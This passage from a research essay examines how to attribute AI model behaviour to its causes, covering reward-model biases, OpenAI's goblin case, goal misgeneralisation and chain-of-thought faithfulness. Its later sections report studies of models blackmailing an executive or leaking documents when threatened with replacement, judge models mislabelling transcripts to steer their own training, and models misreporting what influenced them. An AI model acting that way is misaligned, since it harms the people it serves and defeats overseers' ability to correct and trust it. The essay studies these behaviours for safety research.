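Comparing the original with the first rewrite gives sentiment an effect of 3, but 2 of those points come from the typos. Comparing the two rewrites gives the correct effect, 1. The second rewrite can also be used to check the editing, because it would score the same as the original if the edits had changed only sentiment. When Reber and colleagues ran this check on a public dataset of conversations, the scores after two rewrites differed noticeably from the original scores.

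The method gives unbiased estimates if the side effects of rewriting don't depend on the direction of the rewrite, and if they add to the score separately, without interacting with the feature under study. The first assumption is hard to meet for length. A rewriter told to lengthen an answer may add new facts, and one told to shorten it may then cut exactly those facts. The comparison would then measure length and content together. To measure the effect of length alone, an experimenter has to specify padding that adds no information, and then verify that it added none, for example by asking people who don't know the scores to list the claims in each version.

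The effect can also differ between groups of answers. Padding a short answer may raise the reward by less than trimming a long one lowers it, so Reber and colleagues estimate the effect separately for texts that already had the feature and texts that didn't. The effect on answers the language model currently writes matters most for predicting what training will do.

The test needs a candidate feature. *RewardExplainer* (2026) generates candidates automatically. It proposes explanations for a reward model's preferences and filters them with counterfactual comparisons. It identified six suspected biases from 50 pairs of answers scored by one reward model, including redundant elaboration, prestigious-sounding language and uncertainty expressed in numbers. Data built from those biases made three reward models more robust on two benchmarks of reward hacking and judging bias, while mostly preserving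 their general accuracy. This is useful evidence that the biases were real, but features that no one proposes still go untested.

People can judge the edited pairs too. If both they and the reward model prefer the padded answers, length affects human approval, and more labels from the same people will teach the same preference. If only the reward model prefers them, the fault arose in learning, and the edited pairs can serve as training data. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) builds such data by prompting a language model to improve one attribute of an answer and strictly preserve all others. The prompt then tells the model to verify that the attribute improved but not that the others stayed the same, though checking the others matters more for attribution.

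### What causal reward models assume

In 2025 and 2026, several groups built reward models intended to ignore spurious features from the start. What "ignoring length" means is less obvious than it sounds, as three possible scores for the linear example show:

| | Change with one unit of natural length | Change with one unit of padding | Variance in approval explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval itself, 2C | +1.0 | 0 | 100% |
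| Ordinary regression, 1.2M + 0.4B | +1.0 | +0.4 | 70% |
| Length left out, 1.33M | +0.67 | 0 | 67% |
| Score independent of length, 1.2M − 0.6B | 0 | −0.6 | 45% |

The ideal score doesn't change when an answer is padded, yet it still correlates with length because informative answers are longer. Forcing the correlation to zero overcorrects by giving length a negative weight, so the score penalises both padding and thorough answers.

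In *Beyond Reward Hacking*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) aim for counterfactual invariance, meaning that the score would stay the same if only the spurious feature changed. They considered edited answers too hard to obtain, so they trained for a form of independence instead, adding a penalty that grows when the distribution of scores differs between, say, short and long answers. Independence follows from invariance in their causal graph because length has no link there to the part of the answer it doesn't influence. In a fork, a common cause links the two, so invariance doesn't guarantee independence. Even in their graph, as they acknowledge, independence is necessary but not sufficient for invariance, so a reward model can satisfy it and still respond to edits.

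They tested a second variant that applies the penalty separately within the answers people chose and the answers they rejected. In one experiment, they added the phrase "Yes, you are right." to the start of 80% of the chosen answers and 20% of the rejected ones. They then trained language models on the resulting rewards and measured the share of test questions on which all 50 sampled answers were sycophantic. It was 92.67% with an ordinary reward model, 62.64% with the overall penalty, and 19.78% with the separate penalties. This ranking makes sense because the phrase was more common in good answers, so even a perfect score would correlate with it overall, but not among the chosen answers alone.

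On IMDB film reviews, though, the separate penalties reduced sentiment classification accuracy from about 74% to about 59%, while the overall penalty raised it to about 88%. The right variant depends on how the spurious feature came to correlate with the label, so a developer has to identify the feature and know or guess beforehand why it correlates.

*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) introduces CausalRM, a reward model meant to ignore features that merely accompany good answers, without anyone having to name those features first. It splits its internal representation of an answer into two parts and computes the score from only the first. Training pushes the first part to predict people's choices while keeping as little other information as possible, and pushes the second to contain nothing that would help predict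 them. On maths problems unlike those in training, CausalRM picked the better answer 85.6% of the time, compared with 83.0% for an ordinary reward model. When the researchers planted a stock opening phrase in the training data, CausalRM's accuracy on dialogue fell by 1.7 points on average, while the ordinary model's fell by 11.4.

The planted-phrase result is good evidence about that phrase, but it isn't enough to justify calling the first part "causal". The training objective sorts information by whether it predicts people's choices, and a spurious feature can predict them well too. The evidence on length is weaker still. Yang and colleagues grouped natural answers by length and found that the average score barely changed between groups. But in the linear example, the score that stays flat across natural lengths is 1.2M − 0.6B, which responds to padding more strongly than the score from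 ordinary regression does. A flat line therefore doesn't rule out a length effect, and only a test on edited answers would show whether CausalRM has one.

Another approach corrects the scores after training. *Causal Reward Adjustment* (Song, Song and colleagues, 2025) does this for reward models that score each step of a mathematical solution. The method uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a model's internal activity into separate features, to find features that are unusually active on wrong steps with high scores. It then sets those features to a range of values, recalculates the score for each, and averages the results, weighting each by how common its value is. This applies the back-door formula inside the reward model. When the adjusted scores guided the search for solutions, average accuracy rose from 57.3% to 60.2% on the MATH benchmark and from 77.9% to 79.5% on GSM8K.

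The same intervention on randomly chosen features had almost no effect, so the selected features were relevant. But the formula removes confounding only if the selected features capture all of the confounder and no part of correctness. For example, a feature that is more active on highly scored errors might partly represent a difficult kind of algebra.

*BiasReducer* (2026) makes a lighter correction by editing only the final layer, which turns the representation into a score. For each new dataset, it uses the answers and their scores, but no human preferences, to select which attributes to correct from a predefined list. It improved on earlier methods across five reward models and three benchmarks. Without human preferences, it can't determine whether people value a given attribute in the new dataset, so whoever wrote the list has to make that judgement.

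Fokoué also offers a correction. The method subtracts from content and approval the part of each that length predicts, relates what remains, and gives length a weight of about zero. In the linear example, it gives the content reading a weight of 1.2, as ordinary regression does. Length gets zero because the final score leaves it out. It would get zero even if people really did prefer long answers, so the zero is in effect the analyst's assumption.

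Removing one bias can also strengthen another. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained a small Llama model on a reward model's scores minus a length penalty. The answers became shorter, as intended, but they also expressed more confidence, and accuracy on open-ended trivia questions fell. Training without the penalty left confidence and accuracy unchanged, so the penalty caused the shift.

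Lamparth and colleagues prove that no test on a fixed set of answers can distinguish a successful correction from one that moves the bias elsewhere or overshoots, even if the tester knows the true quality of every answer. The difference appears only in the answers that a language model writes after training on the corrected reward. They therefore recommend optimising at least two language models against the corrected reward and reporting what happens to length, confidence and sycophancy as well as correctness. None of the 30 published corrections they surveyed came with the evidence needed to certify success. The corrections may still have worked, but improved benchmark scores are weak evidence that a reward model now responds only to what people value.

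### The goblin case

In November 2025, after the release of GPT-5.1, OpenAI noticed that its models had begun to mention goblins, gremlins and similar creatures in their metaphors. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% and use of "gremlin" by 52%. The habit grew with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI traced it to a reward. *Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the investigation in enough detail to examine which arrow in a causal graph each piece of evidence supports.

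The first clue concerned the finished model. ChatGPT users could choose a personality called "Nerdy", whose instructions told the model to be playful and to "undercut pretension through playful use of language". Nerdy produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of all goblin mentions. The other 97.5% of responses produced the remaining 33.3%. Per response, goblins were therefore about 78 times as common under Nerdy as elsewhere:

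(66.7 / 2.5) / (33.3 / 97.5) ≈ 78

As OpenAI argued, this makes a general internet fashion for goblins an unlikely explanation. But it doesn't show that the reward caused the behaviour. The instructions to be playful might lead a model to mention goblins even if it had never trained on the Nerdy reward. People who choose a nerdy mentor may also ask more questions about fantasy games.

The second clue came from an audit in which OpenAI used Codex, its coding agent, to compare outputs from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that didn't. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality tended to score the outputs with these words higher in 76.2% of the datasets. If the reward were unrelated to the words, the figure should be near 50%. OpenAI doesn't give the size of the score differences or the number of datasets, which is needed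 to judge how unlikely 76.2% would be by chance.

Holding the task fixed rules out one confounder, since some tasks may invite both goblins and high scores. It doesn't rule out playfulness. The outputs in each comparison differed naturally, so those with goblins were probably more playful in other ways too. Since the reward existed to encourage a playful style, the arrow from playfulness to reward was there by design. The open question is whether the creature word had an arrow of its own:

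- creature word ← playfulness → reward
- the same graph, with an extra arrow from creature word to reward

Both graphs predict what the audit found, and OpenAI's account contains a version of each. Near the start, OpenAI says it had unknowingly given "particularly high rewards for metaphors with creatures", which suggests the extra arrow. Later, it describes a loop in which training rewards playful style and some of the rewarded examples happen to contain the verbal tic. The fork alone can explain this loop.

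Some retellings lose this distinction. The LessWrong post *the goblins are the paperclips* says the reward favoured outputs with creature words "over equivalent alternatives". That would describe a test with edited pairs, in which only the word differs. OpenAI's page describes outputs for the same problem, which may have differed in other ways too.

An edited-pair test would settle the matter, and anyone with access to the Nerdy reward could run it. The key edit replaces the goblin with an equally playful image that involves no creature. "A little goblin is eating your memory" might become "a little bathtub drain is swallowing your memory". Two further edits help to separate the word from the style:

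| Edit | If the reward depends only on playfulness | If it also depends on the word |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the goblin with an equally playful image | No change | Score falls |
| Make the answer plain but keep a literal goblin | Score falls to that of a plain answer | Score stays above that of a plain answer |
| Add a literal goblin to a plain answer | No change | Score rises |

The experimenter should also replace some neutral images with others, to measure the effect of editing itself, and have people confirm that the paired versions are equally playful. If the score changes only in playful answers, the word and the style interact, and the conclusion should say so. The key edit replaces the goblin with something else instead of deleting it because a goblin can be part of what makes an answer playful, and deleting it would then lower the score under either graph.

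The answer affects the remedy. Developers could correct the reward for the word if the word was what earned it, but if playfulness earned it, the model might just switch to another whimsical image. When OpenAI searched the data used to train GPT-5.5, it found that raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons were also tics, although most uses of "frog" were legitimate. This range of creatures suggests that the reward favoured something broader than one word, but that could be creatures or playfulness in general.

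The Nerdy reward could have taught the model to mention goblins under either graph, because training strengthens whole outputs, including parts that didn't contribute to the reward. Under the fork, an ideal update makes playful answers more common but leaves the share of equally playful answers that mention goblins unchanged, whereas under the graph with the extra arrow, that share rises. Outputs saved at different points in training would show whether that share rose, though real updates are imprecise and can also raise it by accident.

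The third clue was that mentions of goblins also became more common without the Nerdy instructions, by nearly the same relative proportion, even though developers applied the reward only when those instructions were present. OpenAI concluded that the habit had transferred from Nerdy training. This is plausible, since the same weights produce both kinds of answer. But we would also expect a parallel rise if some other reward or data source had encouraged mentions of creatures in both conditions. Training again without the Nerdy reward would distinguish these explanations.

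OpenAI describes a second route. Developers reuse outputs from reinforcement learning as examples for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate given answers. If those examples mentioned goblins, the next model would learn to mention them more, regardless of what was being rewarded by then. OpenAI found many such examples in GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4, so the behaviour could persist without the instructions that first prompted it.

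*The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) studies this kind of spread with a cause that the experimenters control. It uses answers that a small open model wrote under a shortened version of the Nerdy instructions and an explicit order to mention a goblin in every answer. Because the order produces the goblins, the setup is useful for studying how a habit spreads between contexts, but it can't show whether a reward for playfulness would have produced goblins without that order.

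OpenAI's remedies don't separate the explanations either. OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, and goblin mentions in GPT-5.4 Thinking dropped. If former Nerdy users then saw goblins mentioned at the ordinary rate, total mentions would fall by about two thirds without any change to the model's weights. For later training, OpenAI both removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the data. That was a sensible way to get rid of the goblins, but if they disappear from later models, we can't tell from that how much each change contributed.

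## Is one conspicuous input the cause?

A striking line in a prompt may have little influence on the model, though people often blame such a line when a finished model misbehaves. Suppose a coding agent skips its tests and someone finds "we ship at 5 p.m." in its instructions. People will soon say it skipped the tests because of the deadline. The weights are fixed, so anyone who can run the model can test that claim by changing the prompt.

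People give salient information too much weight when they explain events. In *Structural models for the mediation of salience effects on attribution*, Fiske, Kenny and Taylor set out to explain how this bias works. *Illusory causation* reports four studies which suggest that people's point of view affects what information they initially take in, which in turn affects their judgments about causes.

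People also single out some causes as more important than others, even when they know the whole causal structure. *Plural Causes* calls this causal selection. According to *Quantitative causal selection patterns in token causation*, people tend to credit the rarer event when an outcome needs several events together, and the more common one when any of the events is enough. If the agent skips its tests only when it sees both a deadline and some routine instruction, people will probably give the deadline most of the credit, because deadlines are rarer.

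Automated methods can make similar mistakes. In an experiment in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), a robot had to pull a book off a shelf, vertically if another book lay on top and horizontally otherwise. In its training demonstrations, horizontal pulls coincided with a white background. The robot succeeded only 44% of the time, because the white background often made it pull horizontally even when that toppled the upper book. A method that compared failed and successful states appeared to identify the upper book as the cause. A different method traced the failures to the demonstrations with a white background, and rebalancing the data raised success to 84%. The failure needs both the background and the upper book, since a horizontal pull is correct when nothing lies on top, but the background explains the wrong choice of pull.

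### Inputs that varied together in training

If two inputs always occurred together in training, a system can rely on either and perform equally well. The standard example comes from *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019). In imitation learning, a system learns to copy an expert's recorded actions. In the example, two hypothetical networks learn to drive from the same recordings. One network's input includes the dashboard, where a light comes on when the driver brakes. The other's input has the dashboard masked. Both predict the recorded actions well, but only the network without the dashboard drives well on the road, because the other has learned to brake when the brake light is already on.

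In the recordings, the light and the driver's current braking form a fork. A pedestrian makes the driver brake, which turns on the light, and the same pedestrian makes the driver keep braking. The light therefore predicts braking without causing it. The trained network's causal graph, though, has an arrow from the light to braking. Because the causal relationship differs between the driver and the network, an experimenter has to change the light in the network's own input to find out what the network uses.

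Real driving data show the same symptom of worse driving with more information. De Haan and colleagues cite an experiment in a realistic driving simulator in which one network also received the car's recent path. That network predicted the recorded actions better than one without the path, but it covered about half the distance and had nearly twice as many collisions.

Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, objected to the causal diagnosis. They argued that the recordings in these experiments included every relevant variable, so there was no hidden confounder. With unlimited data covering every situation, and a network able to represent the expert's rule, plain imitation would learn that rule. They blamed feedback instead. When the car brakes by mistake, that braking becomes an input to its next decision, so it keeps braking and drifts into situations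 that the recordings rarely contain. Both sides agree that the network learned to depend on its own earlier braking, but they disagree about why it did and how to fix it.

Later work produced many remedies. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) targeted the case in which a system repeats its previous action. Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, varied the starting state to find which observations they could safely mask. But Guo, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation*, describe causal confusion as a continuing hazard, because no fix has been shown to transfer between cases.

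In their own case, a small module learns to correct a robot's main model from a human operator's interventions. If the module receives the main model's proposed action as an input, it can cancel that action, and then it has to learn the whole task itself. They therefore withheld that input. With two hours of human data, success at inserting a plug into a socket rose from 10.0% to 53.3%. These figures compare the uncorrected model with the whole method, so they don't isolate the effect of withholding the input.

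The same ambiguity arises when a system learns from reward. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which it earned reward by reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent generally ignored it and went to the right end.

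The agent could still have been heading for the end wall or just moving right. When the researchers made the wall permeable, the agent walked through it all 114 times it got there, which supports the second explanation. Placing the coin at random in only 2% of the training levels made the agent much better at pursuing it. In a replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that spreading the coins over the rightmost fifth of the level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere.

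Raw success rates can hide the problem. In *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, only slightly more than the 55.50% for a baseline agent. An agent that ignores the coin will often run into it anyway. Testing on levels where the two goals coincide doesn't reveal the problem either. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) reports high scores on such levels for every training method in two of its environments, including methods whose agents pursued the wrong goal elsewhere.

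Chance can also determine which input a system relies on. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, apparently following colour rather than shape. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained more than 1,000 agents on a simpler version of the task. When they offered a green line instead of a red one, many agents chose the line, while others still chose the gem. Images reach the agent as separate red, green and blue channels, and yellow appears in both red and green. Agents that had learned to find the goal through the green channel would therefore choose the green line for its colour, regardless of shape. The training runs differed only in their random seed, so an attribution that is correct for one trained model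 may be wrong for another.

*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) compared more than 100 training pipelines for maze agents and found that shape usually mattered more than colour. Features of an early goal still influenced the agents after they had trained on a later one. If the later goal combined a feature that an agent already valued with a new one, the agent learned less about the new one. These regularities can help an investigator guess which inputs to suspect, but the investigator still has to test the model in question.

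### Testing inputs together

For the coding agent that skips its tests, the procedure has four steps:

1. Remove the deadline and see whether the agent skips its tests less often.
2. Replace the deadline with a neutral line of the same length and form, such as "we meet at 5 p.m." Deleting a line also shortens the prompt and moves everything after it, and the neutral line keeps those things fixed.
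3. Add the deadline to prompts that lacked it and in which the agent normally runs its tests.
4. Cross the deadline with the other candidates, running every combination many times. Statisticians call this a factorial design.

Suppose the prompt also contains a note that the tests are slow. Here are two invented sets of results, showing how often the agent skips its tests:

| Prompt contains | If either line is enough | If both lines are needed |
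|---|---|---|
| Deadline and slow-test note | 92% | 92% |
| Deadline only | 90% | 3% |
| Slow-test note only | 90% | 3% |
| Neither | 2% | 2% |

If either line alone is enough to cause the behaviour, removing one of them from the original prompt lowers the rate by only 2 points. An investigator who removes one line at a time will therefore conclude that neither is a cause, although removing both almost ends the behaviour. Step 3 exposes this error, because adding the deadline to a prompt with neither line raises the rate by 88 points. If both lines are needed, step 3 is misleading, because adding the deadline alone raises the rate by only 1 point, whereas removing it from the original prompt lowers the rate by 89.

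Philosophers call the "either is enough" case overdetermination. *Causal Responsibility and Counterfactuals* illustrates it with three marksmen who shoot the same man, where any one shot would have killed him. No marksman could have saved him by holding fire alone, but the article still counts each shot as a cause because the man's death would depend on it if the other two were absent. By the same reasoning, the deadline and the note are both causes of the skipped tests. A developer who wants to stop the behaviour has to remove both, whereas removing either one would be enough if the behaviour needed both.

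Each candidate line doubles the number of combinations, so ten lines give 1,024 prompts. De Haan and colleagues faced the same problem with observations that a driver might or might not be using. They trained one network to work with any subset of the observations, scored it on a sample of subsets, and fitted a linear regression to estimate how much each observation helped.

Sampling random combinations also works for prompts, but a regression with one term per line can hide how the lines combine. For the table, this regression would give the deadline an average effect of 45 points in both columns: (2 + 88) / 2 if either line is enough, and (89 + 1) / 2 if both are needed. Adding a term for the pair would distinguish the two cases.

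Repeated runs matter because a model can respond differently to the same prompt. If a behaviour occurs in 10 of 20 runs, the 95% confidence interval for its true rate is about 30% to 70%. If it occurs in 50 of 100, the interval narrows to about 40% to 60%.

### Threats and goal conflicts

In 2025, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, tested 16 models from several companies in a fictional office. Each model played an email agent with access to all of a company's messages. In one scenario, it learned that an executive was having an affair, which it could use for blackmail. In another, a competitor asked it for confidential defence blueprints, giving it a chance to commit espionage.

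Anthropic varied two factors. With a threat, emails revealed that a new model would replace the agent that day. With a goal conflict, the agent had instructions to pursue a goal, usually serving American interests, and the company was moving in another direction. These are the rates for five of the models, from 100 samples per condition:

| Model | Blackmail, threat and conflict | Blackmail, threat alone | Espionage, conflict alone |
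|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% | 57% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95% | 78% | 100% |
| Grok 3 Beta | 80% | 51% | 37% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 79% | 25% | 17% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | About 0% | 99% |

With neither factor present, no model blackmailed anyone, and only one sample, from Llama 4 Maverick, leaked the documents.

The threat alone led Claude Opus 4 to blackmail 86% of the time in this scenario, so "it blackmailed because it was threatened" is a fair description of that model's behaviour. It describes GPT-4.1 poorly, because GPT-4.1 almost never blackmailed anyone until a goal conflict was added. These results don't show whether the threat was necessary for either model when both factors were present. That would require the blackmail rate with a goal conflict alone, but Anthropic's main results give an espionage rate for that condition. If Claude Opus 4 would also blackmail people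 over a goal conflict alone, its 96% blackmail rate with both factors is overdetermined. If GPT-4.1 would do so, the threat may have been irrelevant to its behaviour.

The espionage results suggest that the threat can add to the effect of a conflict. Claude Opus 4 leaked the documents 96% of the time when it faced both and 57% when it faced the conflict alone. But the conflict-only prompts also made clear that leaking would not increase the model's influence at the company, so the threat may not account for the whole difference.

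Each factor also combines several changes. When there was no threat, emails said explicitly that the model would not be replaced, so the experiment compared a threat with a reassurance, not with neutral text. When there was a conflict as well as a threat, the replacement model had opposing goals, which changed the threat itself. Claude Opus 4's espionage rate also varied with the content of the goal, from 2% to 84% across eight goals.

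Other inputs stayed the same throughout, so the comparisons can't show how much they contributed. Anthropic mentions a possible "Chekhov's gun" effect, in which a model uses the affair because the prompt makes it conspicuous. The control condition shows that knowing about the affair was not enough to produce blackmail, but not whether the affair's prominence made the threat more likely to produce it. An experimenter could test this by placing the affair among hundreds of dull emails, then running both the original and the altered prompt with and without the threat.

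Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) followed up with new scenarios in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*. They note that Anthropic has since reported substantial progress on the original blackmail tests, so the rates above describe models of 2025. Their most controlled experiment changed a single sentence in the prompt. A model had to judge whether Claude Sonnet 4.6 had complied in 18 transcripts where it had refused an instruction on ethical grounds, so the correct label was always "non-compliant". The standard prompt said that developers would use transcripts with that label to train future models out of such behaviour. A reversed prompt said that they would use transcripts labelled "compliant" instead.

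Claude Opus 4.8 gave the wrong label in 74.4% of calls with the standard prompt and 3.3% with the reversed one. For Claude Mythos Preview, the rates were 85.6% and 16.7%, and the rate was 27.8% when the researchers removed the sentence. Reversing the sentence is a better test than removing it because the standard and reversed prompts both mention training and differ only in which label has the unwelcome consequence. The comparison therefore rules out the explanation that any mention of training confuses the judge. Removal was also incomplete, since the prompt still described the judge as part of a training pipeline.

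Lynch and colleagues then tested the sentence in combination with changes to other parts of the prompt. Under the standard consequence, a stricter definition of compliance cut Mythos Preview's wrong labels from 85.6% to 6.7%, but 75.6% of its calls then produced no valid label, mostly because the model deliberately refused. Counting only wrong labels would overstate the improvement. With the same definition, Claude Opus 4.8 gave the correct label in 92.2% of calls. When the researchers kept the original definition and let the judge decline, it still gave the wrong label 16.7% of the time. The effect of the consequence therefore depends on the model and the rest of the prompt.

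Comparisons between models are weaker evidence. The transcripts involved surveillance and AI welfare, subjects on which Claude models often object, so the lower rates for other companies' models don't show that those models would label accurately on other subjects. Anthropic had also refined the 2025 prompts using two Claude models to make misbehaviour more likely. Comparing the same model under different prompts mostly avoids these problems.

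### Asking the model which input it used

Since rerunning a model many times is expensive, an investigator might prefer to ask it what influenced its answer. Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026), in *Did the Model Use That?*, checked such reports against reruns. They gave models questions with a user's suggested answer, and told the models to end their answers with a line naming any information they had relied on. They then asked each question four more times without the suggestion. They counted the suggestion as influential if the model had given the suggested answer and repeated it in at most one rerun, and as non-influential if the model repeated it in at least three or had never given it.

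Of eleven frontier models, nine credited an influential suggestion only 1% to 31% of the time. The other two credited suggestions more often, including ones that had made no difference. GPT-5.5 credited 55% of influential suggestions and 23% of non-influential ones, and GPT-5 mini credited 71% and 65%. Zhou and colleagues summarise this as balanced accuracy, the average of the share of influential suggestions that a model credits and the share of non-influential ones that it doesn't. A model that always or never credits the suggestion scores 0.50. The eleven models scored between 0.50 and 0.66, little better than guessing.

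Training can improve the reports. The researchers took four open models' own responses, corrected only the final line to match the reruns, and trained the models on the corrected versions. Balanced accuracy rose from 0.49–0.80 to 0.85–0.90. Always crediting the suggestion when the answer matches it would also score well overall, because models rarely adopt a wrong suggestion unless it influenced them. A harder test includes only answers that agree with the suggestion. The three main models' accuracy on those answers was 0.69–0.82, so the training had taught them more than how to spot agreement.

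The improvement did not extend to every kind of input. After training on user suggestions alone, the accuracy of one model's reports about software tool output fell from 0.72 to 0.53. Training on four kinds of input fixed that, but accuracy about notes in the system prompt, where developers put standing instructions, barely improved. This matters for claims like "it did that because the prompt included X", since X is often in the system prompt. A model's report can suggest which inputs to test, but it can't replace the test unless someone has checked the model's accuracy for that kind of input.

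The reruns that supply the correct labels can also miss influences, because they remove one piece of information at a time. If a user and a search tool both suggested the same answer, removing only one of them might leave the answer unchanged. The procedure would then label both as non-influential, and training on those labels would teach the model to report that it had relied on neither. This kind of overdetermination did not arise in the prompts with several sources, because those sources supported different answers.

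## Does the written reasoning produce the answer?

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, a practice called chain-of-thought. Suppose a model adds two numbers digit by digit and then states the total. It may have calculated the total from the digits it wrote, which would make the written reasoning a mediator between the question and the answer. Or it may have reached the total internally and written the digits to match. The causal graph would then be a fork, with the internal total as the hidden common cause of the written reasoning and the stated answer.

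A model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token can depend on all the text before it. An experimenter can therefore edit the reasoning, leave everything else unchanged and let the model finish. This tests the reasoning's influence on the answer more directly than asking the model what influenced it. Zhou and colleagues found that asking was little better than guessing.

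### Four graphs and two interventions

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *How Likely Do LLMs with CoT Mimic Human Reasoning?*, worked with three variables: the instruction, the reasoning and the answer. The question itself stays the same throughout. Two experiments are enough to sort each model and task into one of four graphs:

| Graph | Does changing the reasoning change the answer? | Does changing the instruction change the answer if the reasoning stays the same? |
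|---|---|---|
| Chain: instruction → reasoning → answer | Yes | No |
| Fork: reasoning ← instruction → answer | No | Yes |
| Full connection: the chain plus an arrow from instruction to answer | Yes | Yes |
| Isolation: no arrow into the answer | No | No |

The researchers changed the reasoning by replacing numbers in the model's written steps with other digits or, in logic problems, by negating the last third of the statements. They changed the instruction by adding a biased hint, such as "I think the correct answer is" followed by a wrong answer, and kept the model's own steps.

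*Correlation or Causation* (Fu, Bao and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to newer reasoning models and introduced a relative treatment effect, the drop in accuracy divided by the largest possible drop. If accuracy falls from 0.858 to 0.040, the relative effect is 0.818 / 0.858, or 95.3%.

Both studies draw an arrow only if McNemar's test gives a p-value below 0.01. The test compares results on the same questions before and after the change, and counts only the questions whose results differ. If the change had no effect, about as many answers should go from right to wrong as from wrong to right.

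### GPT-4 on addition and multiplication

The same model can have different graphs for two similar tasks. These are GPT-4's accuracies on 500 six-digit additions and 500 three-digit multiplications:

| | Addition | Multiplication |
|---|---|---|
| Answers without writing steps | 0.996 | 0.488 |
| Writes its own steps | 0.998 | 0.816 |
| Receives its own steps back unaltered | 1.000 | 0.858 |
| Receives altered steps | 0.994 | 0.040 |
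| Receives its own steps and a biased hint | 0.826 | 0.848 |

The third row is the right baseline for the last two. On addition, altering the steps reduced GPT-4's correct answers by three out of 500, while the hint reduced them by 87, which is the pattern of a fork. Without either intervention, GPT-4 made a mistake in the steps and still gave the right total in 74.4% of the additions, which fits the same pattern.

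The multiplication results fit a chain. Altering the steps almost eliminated correct answers, and the hint made no significant difference. GPT-4 could get nearly half of these products right without writing any steps, so the altered steps made it miss some that it could otherwise have got right.

Whether written reasoning appears to affect the answer can depend on the intervention. Bao and colleagues found that altering GPT-3.5's steps on addition made no significant difference, so they classed this case as a fork too. But GPT-3.5 got 96.2% of the additions right when told to answer directly and only 67.4% when told to write steps. The two prompts also differ in wording, so the steps may not account for the whole gap. Still, writing steps can make a model less accurate even when changing the digits in those steps has no significant effect.

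### What a missing arrow means

An effect that fails a significance test may still be real. On FOLIO, a set of 204 logic problems, altering GPT-4's reasoning had a relative effect of 7.1% on its answers. With so few problems, this was not significant, so Fu and colleagues drew no arrow in their causal graph. They did draw one for a smaller relative effect, the 1.8% that the biased hint had on the answers of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, to addition problems, because that effect was significant.

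The two studies assign different graphs to some of the same GPT-4 results. On GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems, altering the steps lowered accuracy only from 0.948 to 0.932. This drop was not significant, and Fu and colleagues classed the case as isolation. Bao and colleagues had also given GPT-4 correct steps, which raised its accuracy significantly, to 1.000, so they classed the case as a chain.

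Fu and colleagues interpret isolation as a sign that a model has memorised its answers. But memorisation can't explain GPT-4's 93.2% accuracy on GSM8K with altered steps, because GPT-4 solves only 49.6% of these problems when it writes no steps. It must have used something in the altered text, perhaps by noticing the wrong numbers and correcting them. Isolation can also mean that a model is too weak to test. Llama 2 7B got one multiplication in 500 right, so no intervention could measurably lower its accuracy.

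A chain is also a weaker finding than it looks. The experiments never change the question, so they can't detect whether the model also works directly from it. A missing arrow from instruction to answer means only that the hint had no detectable direct effect on the answer.

### Altered text and spare copies

Bao and colleagues call the altered steps "random", but most of the text is the model's own. They first tried rougher changes, such as mixing up names or reordering steps, but the model typically ignored the altered steps and began a new line of reasoning. They therefore kept the changes that the model did not ignore, which makes an arrow from reasoning to answer easier to find.

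In the logic problems, the last third of the written reasoning was altered because changes to the beginning or middle had no significant effect. The arrow for these problems therefore concerns the end of the text, where the model may already be stating its conclusion.

DeepSeek-R1 adds another difficulty because it writes a long "thinking" text and then a shorter series of visible steps before answering. Its accuracy on multiplication was 0.990. Altering only the thinking changed this to 0.988, while altering only the visible steps lowered it to 0.652.

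The thinking can still affect the answer despite the first result, because it normally shapes the visible steps, and the experiment blocks that route by keeping the steps unchanged. The second result may understate the effect of the steps, because the thinking still contains an intact copy of the calculation. An experimenter would have to alter the thinking and the steps together to find out, as with the deadline and the slow-test note in the coding agent's prompt.

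Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, found such a spare copy within a single text. In the experiments, Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, a small open model, solved addition problems by writing down each carried digit. Hiding the statement that applies a carry from the model disrupted the matching digit of the answer only slightly more than hiding a random statement did. But the statement before it usually gives the same carry, and hiding both caused significantly more disruption than hiding a random pair.

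### The effect of training

Fu and colleagues classed 63% of cases as chains for reasoning models, compared with 30% for ordinary language models. These groups differ in many ways, but three of the models share the base model Qwen2.5-32B. The version trained to follow instructions had a chain on three of six tasks, as did a version trained by distillation to imitate reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1. QwQ-32B, trained almost entirely by reinforcement learning on answers that a program can check, had a chain on five.

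In a more controlled experiment, they applied this kind of reinforcement learning to a smaller model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, using maths problems. The number of chains rose from one task in six to four. These are the relative effects on the three tasks that became chains:

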